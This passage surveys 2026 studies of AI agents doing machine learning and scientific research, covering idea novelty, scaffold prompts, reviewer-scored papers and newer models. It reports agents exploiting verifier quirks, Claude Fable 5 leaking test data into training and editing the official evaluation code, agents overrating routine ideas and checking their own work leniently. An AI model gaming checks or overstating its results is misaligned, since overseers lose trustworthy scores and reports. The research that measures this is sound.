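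For each model and task, the researchers kept the best of three runs, which gave 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories by reading the code changes, the commit history and the agent's journal. In the largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), the agent added several established techniques to a standard approach. Three solutions (1.2%) counted as novel. Another 16 exploited quirks of the verifier, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those.

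The three novel solutions also used familiar techniques. Kimi-K2.7-Code, for example, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture moves and then correcting the result. None of the three came from Opus 4.7, the highest-scoring model.

Three novel solutions is probably an undercount. The researchers checked by hand only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel, so they would not have caught any it missed. They also kept only the best of three runs, which drops unusual ideas that scored a little lower. There is no human comparison either, and an engineer asked to speed up a program would also mostly combine known techniques.

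The same study's scores indicate how much an agent's opening idea decides the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first evaluated version already had 83.7% of its eventual best score, and later work closed only 16.5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. GPT-5.5's first version had 45.3% of its eventual best, and later work closed 46.9% of the remaining distance. Both ran under Claude Code with the same instructions, so the difference comes from the language model or from how well it suits that scaffold.

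*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary machine learning. It starts agents from the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting forest carbon to designing RNA molecules. Agents get 12 hours and eight graphics processors, and never see the test data. On every benchmark, at least one of four agents improved on the published model. The average gain ranged from 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4 to 10.4% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Two benchmarks account for more than half of the Opus agent's total gain across the 20, and its median gain is 5.6%.

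These gains came mostly from routine engineering. Opus tuned settings in 56% of the runs that Zhong and colleagues analysed and changed the network's design in 44%, but it rarely made changes specific to the scientific problem. Routine changes can still improve results substantially. In a task to find volcanic cones in images of Mars, replacing one standard object detector with another raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4.

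The agents usually began with varied ideas and narrowed their search once something worked. An agent might find in the first hour that a certain activation function helped, then spend the rest of the run tuning learning rates and random seeds with it, or building ensembles. The agents were told to get a higher score, so this narrowing may be sensible. Bhushan and colleagues saw a similar fall in novelty on Kaggle tasks, among both agents and people.

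Agents can also misjudge how new their ideas are. Claude Code repeatedly presented cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough, although these schedules, which lower the learning rate along a smooth curve, have been standard for years. An agent that can't tell a routine technique from a new one won't know when it has gone beyond the standard recipes. That weakens any scaffold that relies on asking the model for something different.

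### Instructions that push for bigger changes

Audran-Reiss and colleagues showed that prompts can make an agent's drafts more alike. Li and colleagues tried to do the opposite automatically. They had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the Claude Code scaffold over four rounds while observing LongCat-2.0 work on three tasks about speeding up systems. The revised scaffold instructs the agent to work out what the verifier rewards and to protect its best version so far. It also prompts a check for stalled progress after every five saved versions and, if progress has stalled, calls for one larger structural change. On one task, LongCat responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

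The average gain was 0.12 on the three tasks used for the revision, 0.06 on other tasks about speeding up systems, and 0.03 on such tasks when GPT-5.5 replaced LongCat. There was no clear gain on the other families of task. Li and colleagues suggest that three tasks of one kind provide little evidence about what scores well on other kinds. It may also be because the rule specifies when an agent should make a larger change but not which one. Rewriting slow Python in C is an obvious candidate when speed is the goal, but a model development task may have no equivalent. The researchers didn't test the three instructions separately, so some of the gain may come from protecting the best version.

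In a related experiment, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them on another. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on caching, a tactic from the earlier task, although nearly all the new inputs were distinct and caching only slowed the program down. The agent was applying a recipe to the wrong problem, and in this case we know the recipe came from its own notes. More general lessons carried over better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's notes were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes. With them, its average score rose by 0.093, and the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

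Zhong and colleagues got a larger effect with three short documents that the agent loads during a run. One directs it to the scientific literature and gives it the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on parameter tuning. Another covers how to keep the graphics processors busy. The last is a checklist the agent uses every hour to judge whether it is designing creative experiments or only adjusting settings. The average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. The median for Opus rose less, from 5.6% to about 8.5%.

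The documents made the clearest difference on a benchmark about predicting the state of power grids. Without them, Opus 4.6 cut the error by 64.4% by adding the benchmark's metric to its training objective and adjusting some settings. With them, it used the fact that the metric follows from Kirchhoff's laws and needs no labelled data. It made the metric its main training objective, then refined each prediction by solving the power-flow equations directly, and cut the error by 91.0%. Opus 4.6 could therefore find a method that fitted the physics of the problem, but it hadn't done so under the default scaffold. The doubled average overstates what more adventurous ideas contribute, because Zhong and colleagues wrote the documents after studying failures on these same benchmarks, and the documents also improved the use of hardware.

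### Questions without a metric

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the metric in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Their method, shadow evaluation, gives an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and has the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They used two papers under review for NeurIPS 2026: one on describing and controlling the personas of language models, and one on detecting when new data have drifted from the examples supplied to a tabular foundation model. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model calls, rented graphics processors and access to the open web.

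The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both runs started well, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches, according to the authors. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tabular data tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it began writing a paper to argue that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

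Kirgis and colleagues group the agents' failures into five types: ineffective backtracking, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, poor judgement about what is publishable, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift.

Of the agents' behaviors, ineffective backtracking looks most like a fixed recipe. The agents reran experiments and added checks but never abandoned an approach and started again, although they could have launched a subagent with a clean record to do so. Similarly, when their own reviewing subagents declined to recommend acceptance in all fifteen rounds, the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This resembles adding cross-validation folds and enlarging the ensemble in a competition when the model itself is wrong.

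Following a fixed recipe doesn't explain the agents' poor awareness of resources. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex, that agent used up the same budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. One routine is unlikely to produce opposite errors on the same task. A fixed recipe also doesn't explain why the agents gradually lost track of rules about page limits and exploration time. This happened as the scaffold shortened their working record, which would hurt an inventive agent just as much.

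The agents showed poor judgement about what is publishable, accepting small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets as enough evidence. This may be a default, but it may also reflect an undeveloped skill. Competition tasks never require an agent to decide how much evidence is enough, because the grader determines that. Training on them could therefore leave this skill undeveloped without teaching any recipe in its place. The study cannot test this possibility.

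Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The task required a paper, with no option to give up, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the rerun with another company's model and scaffold reproduced nearly all the failures, so OpenClaw is unlikely to be the main cause. General pretraining and training on scored tasks could each still explain the failures.

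Du and Chung (2026) got much better results with a different scaffold, Station, in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. Station's six agents, built on three language models, choose their own research directions and read one another's results. A supervisor agent keeps each agent working on its proposal for a minimum time, and the agents regularly receive a prompt to consider whether human researchers would find the work valuable. Du and Chung tested agent systems without web access on the questions from three recent conference papers, such as whether a trained game-playing network forms internal plans. They split each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts and counted how many each system rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for Codex and at most 20.6% for AI Scientist v2.

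Without the supervisor and the regular prompt, Station's score on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Codex scored 6.1% on that question, so most of Station's lead must come from something else, perhaps several agents with different models working independently. Station's lowest score, 41.9%, was on a question where the agents had to train their own networks instead of examining a supplied one.

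The remedy here is to stop agents from changing direction, whereas Kirgis and colleagues fault agents for not changing it. The two accounts are consistent if agents give up a hard idea after a weak test and then stick with an easier one. Du and Chung call the tendency to choose easy questions the streetlight effect, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is. This differs from the habit of using LightGBM for tables, because the agent falls back on whatever it can finish rather than on one particular method. Rewards that punish failed code much more than dull results, like those in the competition training described earlier, would encourage the same behaviour, though no study has shown that they do.

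### Research that a program can score

Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt, and on some research tasks of this kind they have beaten people. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. Prime Intellect, a company, had agents search for better ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model about as capable as GPT-2, and they beat the human baseline on a benchmark of training speed and quality. In another project, agents working in parallel looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they did better than the human researchers in a limited comparison.

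A third case is AIDE², an automatic process that changes a research agent's own tools and instructions and keeps the changes that score better. Kirgis and colleagues count it as an example of AI beating experts. It competed against a strong human-built agent. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), that agent scored above all six that Zou and colleagues had evaluated on the 18 tasks of FML-bench, though the gaps between the top agents were small compared with the variation between runs.

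These successes are compatible with the count by Li and colleagues, which found few new ideas. When trials need few resources and the score is reliable, an agent can combine hundreds of known improvements and keep whatever works, for longer than a person would. This is real skill at search and engineering, but it is weaker evidence of how well the agent would do if it had to choose the measure itself.

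Agents can also do research without a numerical score if they can check their work in another way. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field and access to the literature, but no research ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they expected a full review to take months and did not yet know how much was new. They also describe a result OpenAI announced in September 2026, in which about ten thousand agents produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. A proof checker confirmed it. Theory suits this way of working because a proof or a calculation can settle whether a result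 is right. In the two shadow evaluations, the agent had no comparable way to check whether its experiments answered the question.

### Results with newer models

Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. This caveat applies to most of the studies above. ResearchGym mainly tested GPT-5, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

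*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest follow-up with newer models. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and scientific machine learning, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. About half of the problems are exploratory, with no single metric to improve. The agents saw all the conditions, received the original code and data, and had no time limit. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met every condition. The table gives the results for five of the agents.

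| Language model | Honesty conditions met (%) | Research conditions met (%) | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 4 of 15 |

Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, met 20 percentage points fewer of the research conditions than Opus 5.5, so the two rejected papers probably understate what newer models can do. The result of zero successes is also harsh, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record, such as a dated plan. On scientific substance, 83 papers missed a target that the scientist had set, and 52 did not. Of the 90 papers from closed models, 29 did not meet the requirements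 for literature and originality. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers.

Poor backtracking persisted. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found it in 34, while in 58 an agent checked its own work too leniently. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method missed the target for data efficiency and did worse than the comparison method on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper instead of returning to the method. The counts combine all nine agents, so they don't show whether the newest ones backtrack more.

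Claude Fable 5 shows a similar mix of progress and old faults on a task with a clear score. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), it improved a small language model through further training. Its best run reached 54.3% on a set of programming problems, compared with 32.0% for Opus 4.6. In some of its six runs, though, Fable 5 let test data leak into training or changed the official evaluation code.

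*AutoMark* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether new models still repeat one idea. Its agents design watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that let the owner of a key recognise text from a language model. An agent running GPT-6 Astra could submit 11 designs for scoring, and in about four hours it used ten submissions on one scheme and eight variants of it. With one submission left, the next eight agents built and tested 15 new schemes on their own machine before choosing one to submit. All 15 later passed the study's verification. Opus 5 behaved similarly. It used four submissions on one scheme, but when each new agent had only one submission, all 12 submitted schemes were different.

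These are only two runs, and the later agents also began with a fresh record, which may have helped them think of something else. But the language model was the same throughout, so its early repetition did not come from a shortage of ideas. Having fewer scored submissions seems to have encouraged the later agents to explore rather than tune. Many experiments on competition tasks also give agents frequent scores, which may help explain why the agents that Yang and colleagues tested kept reusing a few designs.
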